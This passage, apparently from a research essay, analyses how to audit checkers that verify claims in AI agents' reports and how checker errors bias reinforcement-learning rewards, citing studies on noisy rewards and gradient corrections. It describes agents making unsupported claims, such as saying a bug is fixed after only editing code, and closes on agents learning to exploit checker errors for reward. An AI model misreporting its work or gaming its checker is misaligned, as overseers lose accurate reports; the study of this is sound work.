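Suppose a matcher has judged 10,000 claims, passing 9,500 and flagging 500, and a human labels 100 from each group. Each labelled pass then represents 95 claims, and each labelled flag represents 5.

| | In the sample | Reweighted to 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 96 | 9,120 |
| False alarms | 20 | 100 |
| False passes | 4 | 380 |
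| Correct flags | 80 | 400 |
| False-pass rate | 4.8% | 48.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| J | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The matcher misses about half of the unsupported claims, although it appears to catch nearly all of them in the raw sample. Even the reweighted figure is uncertain, because it rests on four false passes. Four out of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 1.6% and 9.8%, which puts the false-pass rate anywhere from 28% to 70%. Most of the labels should therefore go to claims that the matcher passed.

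Reweighting changes little in the 99-claim check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich. The adjudicator had marked a third of their sampled claims unsupported, close to the 35.3% that their whole pipeline marked unsupported. Using 35.3% as the weight moves the false-pass rate from 59% to 57% and the false-alarm rate from 19% to 21%. These figures are approximate because the 35.3% includes verdicts that the rules decided.

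When the sample is stratified by verdict, precision can be estimated without reweighting. In the example, 80 of the 100 labelled flags were correct, so the estimate is 80%. But an audit that labels only the flags can estimate only precision. Medical researchers face the same restriction because, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, doctors usually apply the confirming procedure only to people with a positive test.

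### How many claims, and how sure

The number of unsupported claims in the sample limits the precision of the false-pass rate. With 50 unsupported claims and a measured rate of 13%, the 95% interval extends about 9 points either way, from 4% to 22%. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts better, runs from 6% to 25%. Finding 50 unsupported claims takes about 1,000 annotations if 5% of claims are unsupported, and 5,000 if 1% are. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way requires about 480 unsupported claims, or roughly 9,700 annotations at the 5% rate.

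Yang and colleagues had 484 unsupported claims, but those claims are not independent. An agent that misunderstood the task may repeat the mistake in several sentences, and a detector that misreads one long log may misjudge every claim that depends on it. The unsupported claims were also concentrated in a few reports. The 57 reports with three or more must have contained at least 336 of the 484.

The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the typical number of claims per group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. The average unsupported claim in this sample shares its report with at least 3.6 others, so *m* is about 4.6. Assuming *ρ* is 0.3, the 484 claims would carry as much information as about 230 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 13% would grow from 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points.

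A *bootstrap* that resamples whole reports avoids having to guess *ρ*. Yang and colleagues used one with 2,000 samples to compare FaithDetector with the plain prompt. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw 409 reports at random from the 409 in the test, with replacement, keeping all the claims of each report together. Some reports appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Score both methods on that draw and record the difference.
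3. Repeat 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Because each draw uses the same reports for both methods, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

Reports from the same repository can also be related. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 between sessions from the same repository on their three main measures, and grouped their standard errors by repository. Their copy of SWE-chat covers 205 repositories, so many of the 409 reports in the other study probably share a repository. Resampling repositories would likely widen that study's interval somewhat.

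### Correcting an observed alarm rate

Once an auditor knows a matcher's error rates, the matcher can judge claims that no human has labelled, and the auditor can correct the total. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims and *A* the share that the matcher flags. Flags come from unsupported claims that it catches and supported claims that it flags by mistake:

*A* = *u* × (1 − false-pass rate) + (1 − *u*) × false-alarm rate

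Collecting the terms in *u* gives *A* = false-alarm rate + J × *u*, and therefore

*u* = (*A* − false-alarm rate) / J

This correction comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the formula for correcting it. With FaithDetector's rates, an observed alarm rate of 8.0% becomes (0.080 − 0.022) / 0.85, or 6.8%.

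*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade answers, and works out when the uncorrected figure is too high or too low. For FaithDetector, the alarm rate overstates the share of unsupported claims when that share is below about 15%, because false alarms then outnumber false passes, and understates it above that point.

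*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two items in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from different reviewers, were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it called 10% of pairs similar, correcting for these error rates would give 8.1%. Each interval comes from resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the two accuracy figures each time, so it reflects uncertainty about both the judge and the papers.

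The formula gives an impossible, negative estimate when the observed alarm rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. For example, if FaithDetector flagged 1.5% of claims, the formula would estimate that −0.9% were unsupported. Chance can cause this in a small batch, but in a large one it means that the false-alarm rate has changed since the auditor measured it.

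Estimates are harder to correct when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns and reported a rate of 0% on one batch. The paper argues that such a result cannot bound the true rate at all without human data. That seems slightly too strong, because if the judge caught a fifth of all errors, zero flags in 1,000 turns would put the true rate below about 1.5%. But the figure of a fifth comes from human labels, and it is a share of error patterns while the 0% is a share of turns, so the two can't be combined in one formula. The same mismatch would arise if an auditor measured the judge's error rates per report and used them to correct an alarm rate per claim.

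Dividing by J also magnifies every uncertainty in the numerator. In the simplified case where the two error rates are equal, the results of Lee and colleagues imply that the corrected estimate can beat the average of the same number of human labels only if the judge's J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. For FaithDetector, whose error rates are unequal, their results imply that human labels alone do better when fewer than about 4% of claims are unsupported.

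### Combining a few human labels with many machine verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the average of the machine's predictions over a large set and subtracts the machine's average error on a small, randomly chosen part that humans have also labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this average error the *rectifier*. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, they showed that the method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the machine makes its predictions.

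Suppose a detector flags 8.0% of 100,000 claims. Humans label a random sample of 1,000 and find 64 unsupported, while the detector flagged 76 of the same 1,000. The detector's rate on the sample is therefore 1.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the claims is 8.0 − 1.2 = 6.8%. The human labels alone would have given 6.4%.

A poor detector can make this estimate less certain than the human labels alone. To prevent that, Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, *λ*, that controls how far the estimate relies on the machine:

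estimate = human share + *λ* × (machine share in the whole set − machine share in the labelled part)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. In the example, the best *λ* is about 0.73, which gives an estimate of 6.7%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and derives the variance of each. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100,000 claims, of which 6.8% are unsupported and humans have labelled a random sample of 1,000. The table treats claims as independent, so real margins would be wider.

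| Method | 95% margin with FaithDetector's error rates | 95% margin with the rates from the 99-claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.6 points | ±1.6 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±1.2 | ±11.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.1 | ±2.8 |
| The same with the best *λ* | ±1.0 | ±1.5 |

A good detector greatly reduces the number of human labels an audit needs. Reaching the margin of error at the bottom left with human labels alone would take about 2,600 labels instead of 1,000. The weak adjudicator saves about 20. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares automatic metrics by how many labels they save, which is a more useful measure than accuracy when a pipeline's purpose is to estimate a rate.

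The margins in the bottom row assume that the auditor knows the best *λ*, but in practice the auditor has to estimate it from the labelled claims. *No Free Lunch* (2025) disputes the claim that the weighted version never does worse than human labels alone, a concern that is most serious when labels are few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if predictions are made independently of the data used for inference, so the detector must not have learned from the labelled claims. If a developer tunes the detector's prompt on the audit set, the detector will look better there than elsewhere and the correction will be too small.

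If some claims were more likely than others to be chosen for human labeling, each label needs a weight equal to one over its claim's chance of selection, the same principle as the reweighting above. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) builds such weights into the method for ranking language models. The weights work only if every claim had a known chance of selection, which excludes samples of claims that users complained about.

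When applied claim by claim, neither correction accounts for extraction errors, because a dropped claim is never counted. Prediction-powered inference can also work on whole reports, since it accepts any numerical score. Humans would list and judge every claim in a random sample of reports, and the rectifier would be the average gap between the pipeline's score and theirs. The login report would contribute 0.4 to that average. If the pipeline's average score was 0.82 over 10,000 reports, and in 200 audited reports its average was 0.81 and the human average was 0.74, the corrected average would be 0.75. This method corrects for errors in both extraction and checking, and because the unit is the report, dependence between claims from the same report is no longer a problem.

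### When the corrections fail

Rogan and Gladen's correction assumes that the checker's two error rates are the same on the labelled claims as on the rest. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average gap between machine and human labels is the same, and that gap depends on how common unsupported claims are as well as on the error rates. Each method fails when its assumption doesn't hold. Lee and colleagues chose Rogan and Gladen's correction because it doesn't require unsupported claims to be equally common in both groups, although Chen and colleagues prove that it has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference when the labelled claims are a random sample.

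Suppose an auditor labels claims early in training, when 20% are unsupported, and reuses the labels later, when 5% are. If FaithDetector's error rates haven't changed, it now flags 6.5% of claims. Rogan and Gladen's correction recovers the true 5.0%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels gives 7.3%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 6.5%, because the detector used to flag slightly too few claims and now flags too many. With labels from the later claims, prediction-powered inference would be correct on average.

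A correction formula can't account for a change in the checker's error rates. If the alarm rate is 8.0%, then 6.8% of claims are unsupported if the false-pass rate is still 13%, but 10% are unsupported if it has risen to 40%. Only new human labels can distinguish the two cases.

Error rates change with the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, J varied much less between the two models. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates can reverse a comparison. In this case study, it produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each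 model and the difference in J between models, both with intervals. Sharing error rates requires that the interval for the difference include zero, but an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe.

These results come from graded exam answers, and no comparable measurement exists for agents' reports. But a policy in training is in effect a series of different models, so an auditor should expect the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers, recommends that developers measure the two error rates, or J and its interval, on answers the policy itself has written, once when training begins and again when it finishes.

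One checker without reference answers reportedly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. With a gap that large, the overall false-alarm rate changes whenever the mix of easy and hard problems changes. An auditor can reduce this problem by measuring error rates separately for each kind of claim, correcting each group's estimate and then combining the results. This takes more labels, since every group needs its own labeled unsupported claims.

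### Precision when unsupported claims become rare

A detector's precision falls as reports improve, even if its error rates stay the same. The table applies FaithDetector's rates (87.0% of unsupported claims caught, 2.24% of supported claims wrongly flagged) to 10,000 claims.

| Claims that are unsupported | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Share of flags that fall on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
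| 20% | 1,740 | 179 | 91% | 9% |
| 10% | 870 | 202 | 81% | 19% |
| 5% | 435 | 213 | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 87 | 222 | 28% | 72% |

J is 0.85 in every row. As the share of unsupported claims falls, the number of correct flags falls with it, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because the large majority of claims were supported from the start. So if a training run penalises every flag and succeeds in making reports more accurate, a growing share of its penalties falls on true claims, and when only 1% of claims are unsupported, most penalties do.

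The table is optimistic in one respect. Training probably removes the easily caught unsupported claims first, so the detector would catch less than 87% of those that remain, and precision would be even lower than the table shows.

Keeping precision at 91% when 1% of claims are unsupported would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%, one twenty-fifth of FaithDetector's. Confirming a rate that low by random sampling would take a lot of labelling, since 10,000 supported claims would contain only about nine false alarms. Labelling only the flagged claims takes much less work. At 1%, FaithDetector would flag about 309 of 10,000 claims, and two annotators could judge all of them to measure precision directly. The 13 unsupported claims it missed would be spread among about 9,700 others, so finding them would still require a random sample of the unflagged claims.

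## How claim errors become noise and bias in the reward

In training, each wrong flag lowers a reward. The harm depends on how the pipeline turns verdicts into a score and how the training algorithm uses that score. The simplest score is the share of extracted claims that pass.

### The expected reward

Suppose for now that the extractor makes no mistakes. A supported claim passes unless the matcher raises a false alarm, and an unsupported claim passes only through a false pass. If *S* is the share of a report's claims that are supported, averaging over the claims gives

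expected reward = *S* × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − *S*) × false-pass rate = false-pass rate + J × *S*

A perfect checker would give each report a reward of *S*. On average, an imperfect checker multiplies *S* by J, which shrinks the differences between reports, and adds the same constant to every reward. *S* is 1 for a report with five supported claims and 0.8 if one of the five is unsupported, so the two reports' expected rewards differ by J/5.

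Individual rewards scatter around these averages. If errors on different claims are independent, the standard deviation of the reward for the fully supported report is √(false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) / 5). The table gives this value for the two sets of error rates measured on SWE-chat.

| | FaithDetector's rates | Rates from the 99-claim check |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Expected reward, all five claims supported | 0.98 | 0.81 |
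| Expected reward, one of five unsupported | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation, all five supported | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Chance that the report with the false claim scores higher | 1.7% | 28% |
| Chance of a tie | 19% | 31% |

These rates are only illustrative, because they come from audits that did not measure a checker during training. With the better rates, the gap is more than twice the noise. With the worse rates, the noise is four times the gap, and estimating the gap to the same relative precision would take about 80 times as many pairs of reports. It is also generous to assume that errors are independent. If errors within a report had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviations would be 0.10 for the better rates and 0.26 for the worse ones.

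A developer could instead reward a report only if every claim passes. With FaithDetector's rates, the fully supported report would earn the reward 89% of the time and the report with one false claim 12% of the time, so J for whole reports would be 0.77. With the rates from the 99-claim check, they would earn it 34% and 25% of the time, and J would be 0.09. This rule also penalizes long reports. Even with FaithDetector's rates, a report with ten supported claims would lose its reward about 20% of the time.

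### Adding the extractor's errors

Now suppose the extractor keeps 95% of supported claims but only 60% of unsupported ones. These two rates are invented for the example, because nobody has measured them on agents' reports. The report has four supported claims and one unsupported claim, and the matcher has FaithDetector's rates.

The extractor drops the false claim in 40% of cases, and the report then averages 0.98, the same as a fully supported report. In the other 60%, it averages about 0.80. The expected reward is therefore 0.87, compared with 0.81 with a perfect extractor. The common shortcut of dividing expected passes by expected extracted claims gives 0.86, which is slightly off because the reward is a ratio calculated separately for each report. A fully supported report still averages 0.98 whichever claims the extractor drops, so the gap between the two reports narrows from 0.17 to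 0.11. This example slightly overstates the effect because FaithDetector's false-pass rate already includes dropped claims.

Invented claims, by contrast, lower the reward. If the extractor adds an unsupported sixth claim to the fully supported report, the expected reward falls from 0.98 to 0.84, almost as much as if the agent itself had made one false statement.

### Noise and bias

An error is *bias* if its probability depends on what the report says, even after we account for whether the claim or report is true. Otherwise it is *noise*. Gupta and Joshi distinguish "systematic" from "random" errors in nearly the same way. These definitions differ from ordinary statistics, where any constant offset counts as bias. For example, a matcher that passes 13% of false claims of every kind raises the average reward, but its errors are noise here.

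The dropped claims in the example bias the reward, even though the example describes them only by whether they are true. An extractor has no access to the records, so it can't determine which claims are false. If it drops false claims more often than true ones, the cause has to be their wording, probably words such as "all", conditions and negatives.

Matchers can be biased in the same way. Suppose a matcher wrongly passes 5% of false claims about edits and 50% of false claims that a bug is fixed, and wrongly flags 2.2% of true claims of each kind. Two reports each contain five claims, one of them false. The report with the false edit claim has an expected reward of 0.79, and the report with the false fix claim has 0.88. Training on these scores favours false claims about fixes over false claims about edits, although a correct score would be the same for both reports.

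How the pipeline treats unresolved claims can bias the reward even if the matcher makes no mistakes. If the pipeline counts them as unsupported, an agent that truthfully reports a check that left no record always loses a fifth of the reward on a five-claim report.

Averaging over many reports reduces noise in the reward but not bias. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) illustrates this with small training runs on school mathematics, which use eight answers per group, 32 groups per step and 80 steps, or 20,480 scored answers. An unbiased error in the average shrinks with the square root of that count, so a standard deviation of 0.18 per report would become about 0.0013, far below the gap of 0.04. The 0.06 that dropped claims added to the false report's reward would not shrink. Averaging is less exact in a real run because the policy changes during training.

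### Group-relative training

The four-step training loop introduced earlier, which scores each attempt against its group, is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Subtracting the group's mean removes anything that all the rewards have in common. In expectation, a report's reward minus the group mean is

J × (*S* − average *S* in the group)

The constant false-pass rate drops out, leaving only J. A checker that passes many false claims at random can therefore still push the policy in the right direction, as long as it passes true claims at a higher rate.

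The same subtraction removes some errors that the whole group shares. If a task's log lacks the test output, the matcher may flag "all tests pass" in all eight attempts, which lowers the reward by the same amount for reports of the same length. But if four of the agents wrote that they could not confirm the tests, only the other four lose reward, and the subtraction does not remove the error. Shared errors seem to be common in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to the same question, though the audit could not separate the checker's errors from the difficulty of the questions.

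An error can also reverse the verdicts for a whole group, which makes the worst attempts look best. This can do less damage than scattered errors. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Division by the standard deviation is a possible explanation. Suppose all eight reports in a group have five supported claims each, and the matcher wrongly marks one claim as unsupported. Seven reports score 1 and one scores 0.8. After normalisation, the seven get +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, the same values as if the eighth had scored 0. Reversing the verdicts for the whole group would give every report the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

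At FaithDetector's false-alarm rate, about 60% of groups of perfect reports would contain at least one false alarm, so most of these groups would still change the policy. If the alarms are random, the changes cancel over many groups, but if they keep falling on one kind of true claim, they steadily push the policy to stop making it.

Normalisation also weakens the signal by more than J suggests. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the expected gradient, the direction and size of the update, by

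J × (standard deviation of the true rewards / standard deviation of the noisy rewards)

This applies to pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose both error rates are 10%, so J is 0.8. If half of the attempts are correct, the true and noisy rewards have the same standard deviation and the factor is 0.8. If 95% are correct, the true rewards vary much less than the noisy ones, and the factor falls to 0.50. The same checker therefore gives a weaker training signal as the policy improves. A variant called *Dr. GRPO* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is exactly J.

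The share-of-claims reward behaves similarly. Suppose half the reports in a large group are fully supported and the other half have one false claim in five. With a perfect checker, the normalised rewards of the two kinds of report are 2.0 apart. The gap is 1.5 with FaithDetector's rates and 0.24 with the rates from the 99-claim check. A gap of 0.24 is 12% of the gap with a perfect checker, well below what a J of 0.22 suggests.

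*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* treats noise as less of a problem. It argues that random flips only rescale and shift the expected reward, that neither change affects GRPO, and that Adam, the usual optimiser, also ignores the scale of the gradient. In its run with 10% of the verdicts flipped, the loss was smaller than the 20% that J would suggest. The argument holds for the expected reward, but GRPO normalises the actual rewards, which include the flips, and the formula of El Mansouri and colleagues accounts for that. The run was also short and used a model of about a billion parameters.

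### Whether noise changes the outcome or only the speed

The experiments on this question all used mathematics or code, where a program can supply the true reward. Gupta and Joshi, who searched up to September 2026, found no training study of agentic verification, and no study that trains on agents' reports seems to have appeared since. The results below are therefore about answers to problems, where each answer is either right or wrong.

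Rad and colleagues ask whether a noisy checker changes where training ends up or only how fast it gets there. In their model, a policy answers a given question wrongly with probability *p*, and the checker's two error rates are the same for every answer. They treat each question separately, make the update steps very small, and average over many samples, so that chance fluctuations disappear. Under these conditions,

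rate of change of *p* = − learning rate × (J / σ) × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, nothing systematic happens, and if J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed, which is why they describe noise as a matter of "rate, not fate".

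In the model, *p* never changes if it is exactly 1, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. For reports, this means that a policy that never admits to an unfinished task can't learn to do so from the reward alone, however good the checker is.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight attempts each. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped them at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, with two passes through the data each time, and measured how many of 594 new problems it solved at the first attempt. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

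| J | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse at −0.1 is much faster than the theory predicts, since a J this close to zero should change the policy slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest the collapse may have sped up because the model, as it got worse, wrote answers that ran past the length limit. The software scored those as wrong, which would have lowered J further.

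It is still an open question whether noisy runs eventually catch up with clean ones. All the runs with a positive J were still improving when training stopped, and every noisy run was behind the clean ones. Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where the runs would end up.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, about eight of the 594 problems, so the evidence that false passes do more harm than false alarms is modest. Rad and colleagues explain the difference by how fast errors disappear late in training, but their late-stage formulas imply the opposite. The share of wrong answers falls as 1/*t*² when there are no false alarms, where *t* is training time, but only as 1/*t* when there are. The checker with only false passes should therefore do better in the long run.

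The general formula does explain the result if we apply it to the start of training. When 12.8% of answers are correct, J/σ is 1.56 for the checker that makes only false alarms and 0.68 for the one that makes only false passes. Correct answers are rare then, so a checker that never passes a wrong answer gives few rewards, but those rewards are a clear signal. Once half the answers are correct, the advantage shifts to the checker that makes only false passes.

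In the sample of reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, 37% contained an unsupported claim. At *p* = 0.37, the checker that makes only false alarms would have a value of 0.77 and the one that makes only false passes would have 0.96, so random false alarms would do more harm. A developer who concludes from the code experiment that false passes always do more harm could tune a report checker in the wrong direction. This holds only for random errors, because false passes that the policy can learn to trigger are far more dangerous.

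### Evidence against "rate, not fate"

Most training runs have a limited budget, and many include a *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiments, but their theory covers it. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Noise weakens the effect of the reward, so this balance point depends on J. El Mansouri and colleagues prove for GRPO that the final accuracy with a noisy checker is strictly lower than with a clean one, however long the run.

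The size of the drop depends on the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 50% accuracy and a pass-or-fail checker, the formula with a penalty weight of 1 gives a final accuracy close to 100% with a clean checker, about 99% with FaithDetector's error rates, and only 62% with the rates from the 99-claim check. With a weight of 0.1, even the rates from the 99-claim check give 99.6%. In this idealised formula, checker errors barely reduce final accuracy when the penalty is mild, so large measured losses would need another cause, such as a run that stops too early.

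The measured losses are large in some cases and close to zero in others. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped true verdicts at random while training five small models with Dr. GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved for some of the results. The last column shows results with a correction described in the next part.

| Model and problem set | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy, corrected |
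|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.3 | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

The last two models had the same problem set, the same error rates and almost the same clean result, yet noise lowered one model's result by 0.2 points and the other's by 27.4. J can't explain that difference. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs left out *ratio clipping*, a standard limit on how much weight one update can put on an answer. They report that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the setup.

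Gupta and Joshi also describe a study that reversed the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. J was 0.4 in that run, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. The theory treats each question separately, and J is −1 for a question whose rewards are always reversed. Good results in such a run depend on the policy applying what it learned from the other questions, which the theory leaves out. Some models may do this better than others.

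The boundary at J = 0 also has an exception. Gupta and Joshi report that training with completely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete many of them from the first 60% of their text. Another is that the clipping rule strengthens habits the model already has. The cause is still disputed, but a developer should compare any checker with random rewards before attributing an improvement to it.

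So a positive J makes improvement likely but not certain in these experiments, and it is a poor guide to how much will be lost. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the conflicting results in much the same way. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower the final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

### Correcting the gradient

If a developer knows the checker's error rates, the training algorithm can allow for them. *Backward correction* replaces each verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, with

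(verdict − false-pass rate) / J

This value averages 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, as it would with a perfect checker. With FaithDetector's rates, a pass becomes 1.03 and a flag becomes −0.15. With the rates from the 99-claim check, a pass becomes 1.89 and a flag becomes −2.69. The average is still right, but each wrong verdict adds a much larger error, and the noise grows as J shrinks.

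This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group by the same amounts and normalisation undoes both. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* therefore feeds the corrected rewards straight into the update, bypassing GRPO's normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues keep the normalisation but divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. In their GRPO run on GSM8K, accuracy was 75.7% with no correction and 75.4% with only the rewards corrected. Adjusting the standard deviation too raised it to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with clean rewards.

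*Forward correction* needs only the false-alarm rate. It gives a passed answer a weight equal to that rate, and a rejected answer the rate minus 1, rather than estimating the true reward. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer's average weight is −J. The policy therefore learns by moving away from wrong answers, and correct ones gain because the probabilities have to sum to 1. The two weights always differ by 1, so the method is equivalent to using the raw verdict with a fixed baseline instead of the group's mean. It doesn't divide by J, so the noise doesn't grow.

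To estimate the false-alarm rate during training, the same paper has a small language model recheck a random sample of the rule-based checker's rejections and counts how many it overturns. On six sets of competition and textbook problems, with four models, forward correction beat the uncorrected rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. Using the small model's judgments directly as the reward did worse than using the rule-based checker for all four models, and left Llama-3.2-3B at 8.7%, below its 12.6% before training.

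Corrections helped far more when the errors depended on the format of the answer. In that experiment the false-pass rate was 20%, and the false-alarm rate was 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for unusual ones such as decimals. J was positive for both, at 0.75 and 0.35, but uncorrected training still took the model from 20.3% down to 17.6%. With backward correction it reached 31.2%, and with forward correction 31.9%. The uncorrected result shows that format-dependent errors can bias the reward enough to make the policy worse, even when J is positive.

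El Mansouri and colleagues also tested real reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. They measured each model's error rates on a labelled fifth of the data and applied backward correction. The correction improved results by 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics with Dr. GRPO, but by only 1.5 and 0.1 points for two models on code, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers.

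One of their comparisons raises doubts about J as a guide to choosing a checker. The first reward model passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. The second passed 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of correct ones, for a J of 0.46. Without correction, Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with the first and 64.0% with the second, so the checker with the lower J trained the better policy. A likely reason is that the measured rates do not describe the errors in training. They made the wrong answers for the measurement by altering numbers in correct ones, and a policy's own mistakes may look quite different.

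In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's mean cancels the correction's shift, which leaves only the division by J. Dividing the reward signal by J has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by J and taking larger steps. Weakening the penalty may therefore produce much of the measured gain without any need to measure error rates. The corrected signal can at best match the clean one on average, but in the table above Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0% with the corrected signal and 65.7% with the clean one. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation, but the result may equally mean that scores vary by several points from run to run, in which case some of the smaller gains are uncertain.

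The checkers that most need correcting, those with a small J, also need the most labels to estimate their error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for how many correct and incorrect examples guarantee an estimate of J within a chosen margin. For an estimate within 10% with 95% confidence, a checker with FaithDetector's J would need about 1,200 of each, and one with the J from the 99-claim check would need about 18,400 of each. The formula is conservative, so smaller samples will often be enough.

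Correcting every verdict with the same pair of error rates only shifts and scales each report's share of supported claims, so it can't change the order of the reports in a group. Using separate rates for each kind of claim could change the order. In the example of the false edit and the false fix, it would bring both reports to an average of 0.8 and remove the bias. This method wouldn't correct for dropped claims, and nobody appears to have tried it in training.

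Corrections also fail when the error rates don't capture the kind of error involved. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, and forward correction did not help even with the true error rate. The equivalent in report checking would be a matcher that accepts the same unwarranted inferences the agent makes, such as treating an edit as proof of a fix.

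## What happens when the agent learns the checker's errors

FaithDetector passes about 13% of unsupported claims, and two different checkers could have that rate. One passes each unsupported claim with a probability of 13%, regardless of what it says. The other always catches seven of eight equally common kinds of unsupported claim and always passes the eighth, such as "the bug is fixed" when the agent has only edited the code. On a fixed set of reports, both would have about the same false-pass rate. In training, the policy can't learn to trigger the first checker's errors, because they are random. With the second checker, false claims of the eighth kind always earn reward, so training makes them more common, and the false-pass rate rises towards 100% even though the checker hasn't changed. An error that the policy can learn to trigger for reward is an *exploitable error*.

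*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and exploitable errors in checking arithmetic, where a program can compute the true answer. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, were trained for 500 steps of 256 answers each to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. The researchers built one error into an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved on the first attempt.

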